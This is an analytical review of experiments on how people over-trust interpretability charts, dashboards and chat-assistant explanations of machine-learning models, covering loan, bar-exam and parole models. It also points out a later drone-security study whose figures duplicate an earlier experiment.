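In 2024, Kaur and colleagues studied the question again with a proper comparison group and attributed the misuse to bounded rationality, an idea associated with the economist Herbert Simon. People have limited time, attention and information, so they rarely examine every option. They settle for the first one that meets their needs, which Simon called satisficing. This often works well, for instance when someone picks a popular dish from a long menu. With a model, it means accepting an answer that looks right on the chart without checking whether it is.

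The researchers recruited 119 people with experience of machine learning, including data scientists, engineers and researchers, and divided them into five groups. Everyone had a live notebook with the census data, including the false ages and the duplicate education column. The control group had an ordinary model, some basic code and links to software that could help, but no interpretability tool. Two groups had ready-made charts, one from a GAM and the other from SHAP. The last two had fully interactive tools, Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard and Google's What-If Tool, with controls for filtering cases, editing values and seeing new predictions. The 2020 survey had not tested such controls.

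Participants answered five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model, and could open a hint for each. One question described a person and asked what the model had predicted and why. A correct answer was that the person would earn more than $50,000, because the positive influences together outweighed the negative ones. One tempting wrong answer was based on a large negative bar in the chart, which was only the model's constant starting value. Another was based on the common assumption that someone who had never married would earn less.

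| Group | People | Minutes on the questions | Mental effort (1–7) | Hints used (of 5) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interpretability tool | 25 | 19.7 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 59% |
| GAM charts | 24 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 44% |
| SHAP charts | 25 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 42% |
| Explanation Dashboard | 22 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 41% |
| What-If Tool | 23 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 42% |

People without a tool got about three questions right out of five, and people with one got about two. (This appears in the paper's abstract as "17% less accurate", but the gap is 17 percentage points.) Kaur and colleagues had hoped that interactive tools would make people think more carefully, but users of these tools found the work harder than those with ready-made charts, asked for more hints, and were no more accurate. One participant found the What-If Tool "extremely burdensome to navigate". The researchers think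 that both groups stopped early, those with charts because the answer seemed obvious and those with interactive tools because the tools were tiring.

The scores are even worse than they look. Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so someone who chose at random would score 40% on average. Adding up the answers from the four tool groups gives a pattern close to random choice:

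| Type of answer | No tool | Any of the four tools | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 55% | 25% | 20% |
| Plausible, whether right or wrong | 39% | 60% | 60% |
| Wrong and not plausible | 6% | 15% | 20% |

The large number of plausible answers is weaker evidence for bounded rationality than the researchers suggest. They treat it as a sign that people settled for whatever seemed reasonable, but three of the five options were plausible, so people who were barely trying would have picked just as many. Everyone also received the same $25 gift card, however well they did. The short times and low scores could reflect either satisficing or carelessness, which call for different remedies. A better chart might help someone who is misled by a prominent bar, but it would do little for someone who isn't paying attention.

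The comparison with the control group is also limited. Its members had a different kind of model, varied enormously in the time they spent, wrote more of their own code and read more documentation, so the experiment cannot show which of these explains the difference in results. The more serious limit for the interactive tools is time, because a person who spends three to five minutes on five questions has little chance to learn an unfamiliar dashboard, let alone investigate the data with it. The result is a reason for caution about first use of such tools, but people who use one every week may do much better.

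This experiment still gives better evidence of overtrust than the 2020 survey, because it measured accuracy and confidence in people with and without tools. The groups with tools were less accurate than the control group, but more confident in their answers and more willing to use the model in practice. This resembles what psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand how something works better than they do.

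The researchers also found that across all 119 people, those who were less confident and more sceptical tended to be more accurate. They suggest that doubt and a little inconvenience can be useful. But the control group was both more accurate and less confident than the others, which could produce this correlation even if doubtful people did no better than others using the same tool. People with more experience of interpretability tools were slightly less likely to choose the answer that merely looked right on the chart, but no less likely to satisfice overall.

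### A tool that takes some effort

As a remedy, Kaur and colleagues propose an "optimally effortful" design, which should require enough work that people cannot answer at a glance, but not so much that they give up. Kaur and colleagues suggest helping users form their own questions, combining interactive features with writing code, telling a story that connects the charts, and drawing attention to uncertainty and possible faults.

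They did not build or test such a tool. The proposal rests mainly on the control group, whose members had to do some of the work themselves and had hints when they got stuck. That group needed about 15 extra minutes to get roughly one more question right. The extra time would be worthwhile for a model that decides who gets a loan, but it might not be for a quick look at an experiment. The kind of effort also matters. Hunting through menus in the What-If Tool was hard work and taught people little, whereas counting the 38-year-olds in the data takes one line of code and would have exposed the false ages.

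Without waiting for more research, dashboard builders could add the number of people at each age to a chart of the age effect, so that a spike in the effect appears above a spike in the number of records. InterpretML's GAM charts already include a similar display of how the feature's values are distributed. Some participants in the earlier studies were still misled despite this display, so a written warning about unusual spikes might work better. However, users could take the absence of a warning as proof that the data were sound.

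### Asking an AI assistant to explain the chart

Many people who are puzzled by a SHAP chart can now ask a language model to explain it. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tested such explanations on 128 end users, as managers might be, rather than specialists who build models. Participants viewed charts from seven scenarios, including SHAP charts and images that highlight the parts of the input a model used. In one condition they saw only the chart, and in the other they also saw an explanation that GPT-5.6 Sol had written from the chart image. They could not ask GPT-5.6 Sol questions or change the chart.

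With the text, people rated their understanding 0.35 points higher on a five-point scale and their trust in the AI system 0.26 points higher. Both ratings rose in all seven scenarios, and people with the least experience of such charts gained the most. A statistical analysis suggested that much of the increase in trust came from people feeling that they understood the system better.

The study measured only what people felt, so it is unknown whether they did understand the model better. The text did not change the model's quality, so the extra trust was justified only if people had trusted the model too little before. A fluent paragraph explaining that 38 is the most favourable age would probably raise both ratings as well. People in the 2020 study made up such explanations themselves, and an assistant could now supply better-written ones.

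*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) examines whether well-written accounts of SHAP scores help people decide or only look helpful. Its subtitle calls them "Trust Heuristics Rather Than Decision Aids", meaning that people treat a good account as a reason to trust the model. It cites two other 2026 studies consistent with this. Shymanski and colleagues found that the fluent wording and framing of language models' explanations sustained people's trust in wrong answers. Spillner and colleagues found that people's stated trust did not match how much they relied on the system.

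None of this evidence covers data scientists who use an assistant in their own notebooks, who could do better. An assistant that sees only the plot can describe the spike at 38 but cannot find its cause. One that can run code could count the records at each age, find that too many high earners are exactly 38, and look into where those ages came from. A fair test would give practitioners both kinds of assistant with the same flawed data and count how many of the planted problems they found.

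## When added charts make a biased model look fair

The rearranged charts in the 2020 survey of data scientists were wrong, so a careful reader could have noticed. Charts can also mislead when every number on them is right. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that discriminates by race and sex, then showed it to people alongside either a few charts or many. Those who saw the most charts trusted the model most, although none of the charts helped them judge whether it was fair.

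*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) reports that clearer charts of a biased model lowered people's trust in it. This seems to be the opposite of the earlier result, but the two are compatible because adding information to a page doesn't always answer the viewer's question.

### A model that fails every Black man

Correll and colleagues' model predicts whether a candidate will pass the bar exam, the test for becoming a lawyer in the United States. Its only rule is that Black men will fail and everyone else will pass. The researchers wrote it for the experiment, using records of about 20,000 people who took the exam between 1991 and 1997. They had in mind the controversial use of automated systems to assign school exam grades.

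The model uses no information about a candidate's studies and is still right 93.7% of the time. This is because of class imbalance, meaning that one outcome is far more common than the other. *Predictors of Bar Passage* (Law School Admission Council, 1998), the study that supplied the records, reported that 21,886 of 23,086 participants eventually passed. Predicting a pass for everyone would therefore be right 94.8% of the time.

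The rule changes the prediction only for Black men, who are a small part of the data. In LSAC's figures, 77.6% of Black participants passed (1,062 of 1,368). Suppose that 200 of every 10,000 candidates are Black men and that they pass at this rate:

| | Passed | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men (model predicts "fail") | 155 | 45 | 200 |
| Everyone else (model predicts "pass") | 9,325 | 475 | 9,800 |
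| Total | 9,480 | 520 | 10,000 |

The model is right about 45 Black men and 9,325 other people, or 9,370 of 10,000 (93.7%). Compared with predicting that everybody passes, the model correctly identifies 45 more failures but wrongly fails 155 people.

Other summary figures would have revealed the model's flaws. In this example, it misses 475 of the 520 real failures, and 78% of its "fail" predictions are wrong. Equality of opportunity, a common test of fairness, requires that qualified people have the same chance of a favourable prediction whatever their group. Among candidates who really passed, the model predicts "fail" for every Black man and "pass" for everyone else.

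### Three versions of the page

The participants were people recruited online and paid by the hour. Each of them looked at eight candidates in random order, saw the model's prediction for each, and judged whether the candidate would pass. The researchers assigned them at random to one of three displays:

- The baseline display (28 people) had the candidate's profile, the model's prediction, and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model.
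- The middle display (27 people) added statistics about the model's accuracy.
- The fullest display (28 people) also added histograms of the candidate's scores and short profiles of the three most similar candidates.

Correll and colleagues call these displays dashboards, but they describe no controls for participants to use. Participants read each page in an online survey and answered questions about it. They could not filter the results by race or edit a candidate's details, so the study tests how people react to a crowded page rather than how they explore one.

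The researchers designed the additions to mislead without including false numbers. An accuracy of 93.7% sounds impressive to anyone who doesn't know that 94.8% of candidates pass. The profile and histograms covered every item in the data, which suggested that the model used all of them when it used only two. The additions showed similar candidates' real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which made it harder to notice that the model predicted that every Black man would fail. The researchers also left out a feature importance chart, which would have shown that the model used only race and sex.

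### What the extra charts changed

| Measure | Fullest display | Other displays |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 82.6% | 69.5% |
| Over-reliance | 89.3% | 75.3% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (score) | 34.2 | 26.4 |
| Trust in the model (score) | 25.3 | 16.8 baseline, 20.1 middle |

All four measures differed significantly between displays. Trust differed clearly between the fullest display and the baseline, but the middle group did not differ significantly from either.

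The over-reliance figures are hard to interpret because the paper describes them only as a percentage "of errors". This usually means the share of the model's errors that participants accepted, but it could also mean the share of participants' own errors that came from following the model. Across all three groups, people agreed with the model 73.9% of the time and were right 66.6% of the time. Those averages fit the usual meaning only if about one of the eight predictions was wrong, in which case 89.3% would mean that 25 of 28 people misjudged a single candidate. They fit the other meaning if the model was wrong about nearly half of the candidates. Under either meaning, the fullest display did not make people better at resisting the model's mistakes.

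Part of the rise in agreement may have come from the information in the charts rather than from greater trust in the model. LSAC found that law school grades and admission test scores were the strongest predictors of passing. A histogram showing that a candidate has high scores is therefore a good reason to predict a pass, which is also what the model predicts for most people. The trust ratings are better evidence of overtrust because they come from direct questions about the model.

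The evidence on fairness is weaker. Participants rated the model from 1 to 7 on four questions, about race, gender, bias in general and ethics in general. Only the ratings on race differed significantly between groups. The model's average rating for fairness across races was 3.9 in the baseline group and 4.8 in both other groups. The p-value was 0.035, so the difference would not remain significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction for four questions, which would require 0.0125 or less. Ratings on the other three questions also tended to be more favourable when participants had more information, but this could be due to chance.

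Participants' written comments showed a similar pattern. In the baseline group, which saw the least information, 12 of 28 people raised a problem with race or gender, and 8 of 28 said that important information was missing. Both remarks were less common in the groups that saw more.

None of the 83 participants described the model's rule correctly. Three, one from each group, came somewhat close, for instance by naming race and family income. One person wrote that the model had "no racial or gender bias". A law student thought the model was unfair because test scores, grades and class rank are imperfect predictors of who will pass, but the model used none of them.

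### What makes a chart trust junk

The term in the study's title comes from *Trust Junk and Evil Knobs* by Wall, Matzen and colleagues (2024). They reviewed 65 papers and collected nine claims about what raises people's trust in AI systems. The claimed factors include a high stated accuracy, information about who made the model, additional views of the data, an attractive design and interactive controls. They compare these design choices to knobs that a designer can turn up too far. They use "trust junk" for parts of a display that raise trust but have no meaningful connection with the model or the data, such as the logo of a respected organisation.

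Correll and colleagues use the term more broadly. Their accuracy figure and histograms correctly described the model and the data, and were junk only because the important question was whether the model was fair. The same histogram would be useful to a tutor who wanted to know which candidates needed help. A dashboard builder therefore can't tell whether a chart is junk without knowing what the viewer is trying to decide.

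Accurate but irrelevant charts could raise trust in at least two ways. The mere presence of an explanation may reassure viewers. Wall and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations with no information in them raised trust as much as real ones did. The charts may also distract viewers from the pattern of predictions. Either effect could have occurred in Correll and colleagues' experiment, which cannot distinguish between them.

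More information does not always increase trust. Wall and colleagues describe a study of COVID-19 forecasts in which people gave the highest trust ratings to some of the simplest charts, which showed a single forecast or one shaded range. People also predicted the death toll poorly from those charts. Charts with six to nine separate forecasts did fairly well on both trust and accuracy, and adding more forecasts did not help further.

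Even relevant information can backfire if there is too much of it or if viewers can't interpret it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018) asked people to predict apartment prices with a model's help. People who saw the full workings of a model with eight inputs were the worst at anticipating its output and at predicting prices themselves. People who saw a model's workings were also less likely to correct a large mistake it made. The researchers suspected that the extra detail kept them from noticing that an apartment was unusual.

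*Misplaced Trust* (2020) offered participants videos about a model and found that those who watched them followed the model more, even when it was wrong and the video showed that it had given its own answer a very low probability. Participants who knew more mathematics and machine learning understood what the low probability meant, and they rejected more of these errors after watching the video about the prediction.

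Controls can also be trust junk. Wall and colleagues compare some of them to pedestrian crossing buttons that are not connected to anything and only give people a feeling of control. Dashboards written by language models sometimes accidentally contain controls that do nothing.

### When clearer charts lower trust

Kaufman and colleagues studied a model with a less obvious bias. It recommended whether to give someone a loan, based on age, education, occupation, weekly hours and sex. In a test it approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women.

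The researchers ran eleven online surveys with 818 people, about three-quarters of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. In six of the surveys, participants saw the same loan decisions explained by one of six well-known displays. Waterfall plots show SHAP scores as a staircase of bars, and force plots show them as a single divided bar. LIME draws a bar for each feature, and ELI5 lists the contributions in a coloured table. Ceteris-paribus profiles are partial dependence plots for a single person. Anchors gives a rule, based for example on age and occupation, that almost always leads to the same decision.

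Each participant saw three men, three women, and a man and a woman who were identical except for their sex but received different decisions. This pair was direct evidence of discrimination. The participants answered questions about what the model had decided and which features had influenced it, then rated their trust in the model and said whether it seemed biased.

| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
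|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

The main difference is between the four displays that directly show how much each feature contributed and the two that leave viewers to infer it. People understood the first four better, saw more bias in the model and trusted it less. Those four did not rank the same on every measure. For example, LIME had the highest comprehension, but the force plot had the lowest trust.

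The questions were about which features mattered most, so they favoured some displays over ceteris-paribus profiles, which are not designed to show that. Their low score therefore doesn't mean they are useless for other purposes, such as finding out what an applicant could change to get a loan.

### How perceived bias connects comprehension and trust

Across all six displays, people who understood the model better trusted it less, with a modest correlation of −0.28. Kaufman and colleagues used a mediation analysis, which tests whether one thing affects another through a third, to ask whether perceived bias could explain this. The proposed explanation is that people who understand the model notice its bias and therefore trust it less.

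The analysis fits two equations to the scores:

perceived bias = constant + 0.27 × comprehension

trust = constant − 2.35 × perceived bias + 0.05 × comprehension

The indirect effect is 0.27 × −2.35, or about 0.63 points less trust for each extra point of comprehension. The direct effect, 0.05, is too small to distinguish from zero. So among people who saw the same amount of bias, those who understood the model better trusted it about as much as the others did.

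People who saw LIME scored 17.3 points higher on comprehension than people who saw the ceteris-paribus profiles. The equations predict that they would trust the model about 10 points less, and they actually trusted it 8.1 points less.

A mediation analysis cannot prove this causal chain, because careful or sceptical people might both answer more questions correctly and be more inclined to suspect a model, whatever the display. The measure of perceived bias is also broad, since it included people who thought the model used unnecessary features or left out necessary ones. Someone might think a loan model should have used credit history without suspecting discrimination.

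### Three experiments on cause and effect

The researchers tested the chain in three experiments that changed the display or the model and compared the results. They report effect sizes as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
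| Add exact contributions to ceteris-paribus profiles | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replace the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Use a busier display instead of a simpler one | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

The only interaction that Kaufman and colleagues describe was in these surveys. In the experiment on exact contributions, some participants could hover over a profile to see how much a feature had raised or lowered the prediction. In the other two experiments, they could hover over a new display that combined parts of several tools. They could reveal more information but could not change an applicant's details or rerun the model.

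The exact contributions improved comprehension considerably, made the bias easier to see and reduced trust, as the proposed chain predicts. The experiment with two models shows that trust also depends on whether the model is biased. One group saw a model that the researchers had trained to approve men and women, and older and younger people, at similar rates. They trusted it more than the other group trusted the biased model, although both groups used the same type of display. This is the best evidence in the study that a clear display can help people adjust their trust to the model's quality. But the researchers did not compare clear and unclear displays of the fair model, so they have not shown that better understanding makes people trust a fair model more.

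The experiment with the busier display is closest to the bar exam study. The model was equally biased in both versions. One version added ceteris-paribus profiles that appeared when a participant hovered over a feature, and the other removed the numbered axes for simplicity. People who saw the busier version understood the model about as well as the others did, but perceived less bias and trusted the model more. The versions differed in their plots, axes and interaction, so any of these could have caused the effect.

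The effects of around 0.2 may be less certain than they look. Kaufman and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for them, which is surprising with only about 75 people in each group. The tests probably counted each person's answers to different scenarios as separate observations, although answers from one person tend to be alike. This matters less for the effects on comprehension and trust in the first two rows of the table, which are larger.

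How people thought the model would treat them was linked to a much larger difference than the display was. Those who expected it to give them a loan, or thought it would be right to refuse them, trusted it far more (d = 1.26) and saw less bias in it (d = −0.98). A well-designed chart may do little to change the mind of someone who expects to benefit from the model.

### More information and relevant information

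In both studies, the people who saw less bias in the model tended to trust it more. Correll and colleagues added true information that had nothing to do with fairness, and fewer people raised concerns about race or gender. Kaufman and colleagues added the exact contribution of each feature, including sex, and people saw more bias. Both additions gave people more information, but only the second helped them judge whether the model was fair.

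Readers in Kaufman's study had the relevant figures in front of them but still perceived less bias when more plots surrounded those figures. Showing relevant figures may therefore not be enough, and a designer could gain less by adding a useful chart to a page of ten others than by showing that chart alone.

No experiment has varied both the number of charts and their relevance to fairness. That would take one biased model and four displays, one for each combination of few or many charts and relevant or irrelevant ones. The bar exam study had no display with many relevant charts, so it cannot show how much of the extra trust came from the number of charts and how much came from the researchers' decision to leave out those that would have revealed the model's bias.

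A study of parole decisions gives some evidence that relevant charts can make decisions fairer. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 non-experts made parole decisions on their own, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. Their decisions showed less ethnic and sex bias with the chart than when they decided on their own, but were only marginally fairer than with the recommendation alone. The chart therefore accounts for little of the improvement. The bias values also came from a random number generator, so the study shows how people respond to a warning but not whether a real model's chart would warn them correctly.

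The bar exam result needs repeating with more people, because in groups of 28 each person changes a percentage by 3.6 points. The model was also extreme, since few organisations would knowingly use a rule based on race and sex alone. A subtler bias might be easier to hide under irrelevant charts, or it might leave less for people to overlook. Kaufman's model was more realistic, but bias against women is so widely discussed that seeing sex among the inputs may have made participants wary. Some called even the fairer model discriminatory because sex was an input.

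Most participants in both studies were lay people with no stake in the decisions. Experts might do better, although data scientists misread interpretability plots too. A lawyer or loan officer would also know things the participants did not, such as how many candidates normally pass the bar exam. One line on the page stating that 94.8% of candidates pass would have made the model's 93.7% look much less impressive to everyone.

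Neither study let people test the model. With an editing control like the one in the What-If Tool, a viewer could change a candidate from a Black man to a white man, keep everything else the same, and see the prediction switch from "fail" to "pass". That edit would reveal more about the model's fairness than all the charts in the fullest display, but the viewer would have to think of trying it. Someone who changed the candidate's grades instead would see the prediction stay the same, and might wrongly conclude that the original grades were already good or bad enough to decide it.

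## Static, interactive and conversational explanations compared

To test whether interaction helps people, several experiments gave some participants controls or a chat assistant and others a static page or no explanation. The results depend on whether the researchers measured understanding, self-reported trust in the model, or which advice people followed.

### Exploring an admissions model

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, asked 199 people recruited online to work out how an algorithm selects students for a master's programme. The algorithm added up weighted scores for 15 attributes, such as grades and test results, and placed each applicant in one of four categories from "strong reject" to "strong accept". The applicants were fictional, but their attributes matched the published statistics of a real university.

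Participants saw one of five pages, chosen at random. The control page only listed the attributes. Two static pages let people browse a fixed set of applicants and the decisions about them. Two interactive pages let people change an applicant's attributes and see the new decision. One static page and one interactive page also had a bar chart showing how the attributes added up to the decision.

Participants then answered 12 questions, such as which of two changes would help an applicant more. Three were about attributes whose names the researchers had hidden, so that nobody could answer them just by knowing that good grades help.

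| Page | Correct answers (of 12) | Self-rated understanding (1–7) | Minutes | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Static | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| Static with bar chart | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 4.7 |
| Interactive | 6.9 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 4.7 |
| Interactive with bar chart | 7.5 | 5.4 | 11.9 | 4.5 |

People with interactive controls answered 1.5 to 1.8 more questions correctly than people with the matching static page. Cheng and colleagues put the advantage at about two questions, but they seem to have counted the control group among the static readers. People with interactive controls also took over four minutes longer. Participants chose how long to spend, so some of the gain may come from the extra time rather than the controls. The paper also describes participants as using the pages to answer the questions. If the pages stayed open during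 the quiz, someone with interactive controls could have entered a profile and read off the answer without understanding much.

Trust hardly changed, and no page differed significantly from the control page. Participants who understood the algorithm better did not trust it more. Judging by their comments, this may be because some were uneasy about a machine making such a decision, however it worked, and others distrusted the algorithm because of the hidden attributes, which appeared on every page. A slider could not have removed either objection. The experiment also did not measure reliance, because it gave participants no advice to accept or reject.

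Later studies have called much simpler pages "interactive". *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) cites Cheng and colleagues' result as a reason for comparing static and interactive versions. Its interactive version was a flowchart with buttons that opened written descriptions, so readers could uncover more text but could not test a guess about the model.

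### Understanding a model and making better decisions

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested whether interaction also improves decisions. They ran three tasks with 1,296 people each:

- predicting whether a defendant would break the terms of release before trial;
- predicting whether a defendant would reoffend within two years;
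- deciding which of five professions a short biography described.

The static explanation coloured the features that mattered most and showed the model's prediction. The interactive one also let people edit a defendant's record with sliders and menus, or delete words from a biography, and see how the prediction changed. Some groups saw explanations only while practising on a few examples, and others also saw them while deciding. One group had no help.

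Each person judged 20 cases, half of which were unlike the data that the model had learned from. In the first task, for example, the model had learned only from defendants aged 25 or over, and the unfamiliar cases were younger. Liu and colleagues expected people to be better at catching the model's mistakes on such cases. The accuracy of people without help and of the model alone was:

| Task | People, familiar cases | Model, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases |
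|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release before trial | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

Interactive explanations did not lead to more accurate decisions than static ones in any of the tasks, on familiar or unfamiliar cases. They did not reduce over-reliance either. With 216 people in each group, the experiment would probably have detected a fairly small benefit. Yet in both tasks about defendants, people with interactive explanations were more likely to say the help was useful. They also spent longer on the experiment, typically 12 minutes instead of 7.

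People who had help came closer to the model's accuracy on unfamiliar cases, mainly because the model did worse on those cases. In the first task, they also agreed with fewer of the model's errors. But so did people who had never seen a prediction and could match the model's answers only by coincidence. The lower agreement therefore does not show that participants had spotted the model's mistakes.

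These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, because knowing how a model behaves is different from knowing when it is right. Suppose a viewer edits a defendant's age and sees the prediction change from "will reoffend" to "will not" at 30. The viewer has learned something true about the model and would do well in a quiz about it. But the edit doesn't show whether this defendant will reoffend, which is what the decision depends on.

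Interaction may also have drawn attention to the wrong features. Afterwards, participants named the three features that had influenced them most. In the first task, those who had used interactive explanations named age and type of offence more often than the others, and previous convictions less often. In the second, they named race and sex more often. Liu and colleagues suggest that interaction may reinforce people's existing biases, but the analysis was exploratory, and race was among the three features most closely related to reoffending in those data.

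In a pilot study with 15 students, some hardly touched the controls and others played with them at great length. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." Liu and colleagues added a demonstration video and a count of how often people had used the controls, but still found no gain in accuracy in the main experiment.

### How closely people read still explanations

One argument for interactive explanations is that people may barely look at an explanation if they don't have to do anything with it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) came across this problem by accident. Participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, saw an AI's suggestion, and then decided again. Some saw no explanation, and others saw a static one, shown as coloured data, a bar chart or text.

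The researchers hid an instruction in one of the explanations, telling participants to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. In 44.8% of all cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation.

However, the hidden instruction was in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with what every participant had already decided. Participants generally spent about half as long on suggestions that agreed with them as on those that did not. The 87% is therefore too high an estimate of how often people ignore an explanation that might change their minds. Fast decisions were also no less accurate than slow ones, perhaps because people took longer over harder cases.

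### A dashboard and three chat assistants

He and colleagues ran an experiment comparing the five-tab loan dashboard with chat assistants. The assistants did not let people move on until they had opened at least two kinds of explanation.

The 306 participants, most of whom had no background in machine learning, each judged ten loan applicants. For each one they made a decision, saw the AI's advice, and decided again. The AI was right about seven of the ten applicants. Participants earned a small bonus for every correct decision. There were five groups:

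- The control group saw the AI's advice without an explanation.
- The dashboard group could open any of the five explanations and edit the applicant's details.
- The scripted chat group reached the same explanations by choosing questions from buttons and menus.
- The guided chat group had a similar assistant that also referred back to the three features each participant had named as reasons for their first decision.
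- The language model group could type any question. GPT-4 chose a suitable explanation method, ran it and wrote an answer.

The paper reports how often each group agreed with the AI and how often it was right. Everyone judged the same ten applicants, so these two averages are enough to work out how much good and bad advice each group followed. The dashboard group agreed with the AI on 8.6 applicants out of 10 and was right about 6.5. If its members followed r pieces of correct advice and w pieces of wrong advice, then

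r + w = 8.6

r + (3 − w) = 6.5

because they were right whenever they followed correct advice or rejected one of the three errors. This gives r = 6.05 and w = 2.55, so they accepted 2.55 of the 3 errors, or 85%. The same calculation for every group gives:

| Group | People | Minutes | Correct advice followed | Errors accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 61 | 22 | 76% | 70% | 62% |
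| Dashboard | 61 | 34 | 86% | 85% | 65% |
| Scripted chat | 62 | 52 | 90% | 87% | 67% |
| Guided chat | 61 | 45 | 85% | 85% | 64% |
| Language model chat | 61 | 62 | 87% | 93% | 63% |

The explanations made people follow more of the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. The gains and losses largely cancelled out, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. No group was as accurate as the AI alone, which was right 70% of the time.

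Relative self-reliance measures how often participants kept a correct first answer when the advice was wrong, so it leaves out errors they had already made themselves. The rate was 57% in the control group, 29% in the dashboard group, 23% in the scripted chat group, 26% in the guided chat group and 11% in the language model group. All four groups with explanations did significantly worse than the control group, and the language model group also did significantly worse than the dashboard group. These percentages are rather imprecise because each participant received only three pieces of wrong advice.

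The chat assistants' one advantage appeared when participants started with a wrong answer and the AI was right. The scripted chat group switched in 60% of these cases, compared with 35% for the control group. No other group differed significantly from the control group on this measure.

Trust changed much less than reliance. Of the three questionnaire scales He and colleagues used, only the one about how understandable and predictable the system seemed showed a difference. The dashboard group and the groups with scripted and guided chats scored higher on it than the control group. The language model group did not, although it abandoned more correct answers than any other group. A company that judged the assistants by asking users about trust would have missed the most serious problem.

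The comparison between the dashboard and the language model is weaker than the others. He and colleagues recruited the language model group later, as a follow-up outside their preregistered plan, so they did not assign people at random between it and the other groups. Its members also looked at different explanations, opening partial dependence plots about 4 times each on average, compared with 13 or 14 times in the scripted and guided chats. The fluency of GPT-4's answers may therefore not be the only cause of the extra over-reliance.

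The experiment also does not isolate the effect of interaction. The control group had neither interactive controls nor explanations, and no group saw the same five explanations as static images. The dashboard group's extra reliance could therefore have come from the explanations alone.

### The illusion of explanatory depth as an inference

He and colleagues attribute the over-reliance to the illusion of explanatory depth, but they inferred this false sense of understanding from their results and did not measure it. A direct test would ask people to rate their understanding of the model, explain in detail how it reaches a decision, and then rate their understanding again. A lower second rating would show that they had overestimated what they knew.

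Participants who gave higher questionnaire ratings for how much the explanations had improved their understanding followed the AI more often, and were more likely to give up a correct answer for a wrong one. An illusion of understanding could have caused this over-reliance, but the same pattern could arise if trusting people gave higher ratings to everything. He et al. found that people's general propensity to trust was related to nearly all of these measures.

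Better evidence comes from comparing the features participants named as important with those SHAP ranked highest for the model. The language model group matched SHAP's ranking significantly less well than the other groups with explanations. They did not rate the explanations as less clear or less useful, so they apparently understood less without noticing. But participants named the reasons for their own decisions, so someone who understood the model's priorities perfectly but disagreed with them would also score badly.

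The over-reliance could have simpler explanations. Every method on the dashboard explains the AI's prediction, and most list reasons for it. A person who opens several methods therefore reads many reasons to accept the prediction, and may be persuaded without feeling any special insight. The language model group also spent about an hour on ten decisions, and tired people may be more willing to accept the AI's prediction.

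Cheng and colleagues' experiment suggests that interaction doesn't always create this illusion. Their interactive pages raised both actual and self-rated understanding. Adding the bar chart raised people's scores without making them feel they understood more. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the chart made people aware of how complicated the algorithm was. A written answer from a chat assistant can hide that complexity.

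### A drone-security study with matching figures

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for people checking security alerts from drones. The 57 participants, all with some experience of AI, reviewed 20 alerts from a model whose predictions were correct for 14 of them. One group had no explanations, one had a dashboard, and one could question an assistant that used the language model Llama 3.1. Both the dashboard and the assistant let people change an alert's values and get a new prediction.

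Participants rated the chat slightly more useful than the dashboard (4.10 compared with 3.90) and gave the two similar ratings for trust (4.23 and 4.20). The paper gives no significance tests for these differences, and with about 19 people in each group they could easily be due to chance. The chat group kept a correct answer when given wrong advice in 11% of cases, compared with 29% for the dashboard group and 57% for the control group.

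These percentages are the same as those in He and colleagues' study. The main results table has 30 averages and standard deviations (a measure of how much people varied), and 28 match He and colleagues' to the second decimal place. The other two are accuracy figures. All five test statistics are also identical, although one experiment had 306 people in five groups and the other had 57 people in three.

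Two separate experiments would practically never produce such a match. The self-reliance statistic, 38.26, also doesn't fit the smaller study. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations gives about 38 for He and colleagues' groups, but only about 10 for three groups of 19. Nguyen and colleagues neither cite the loan experiment nor explain the match. Until they explain it, their reliance figures are not independent evidence that chat is riskier than a dashboard, and that conclusion rests mainly on one follow-up group of 61 people.

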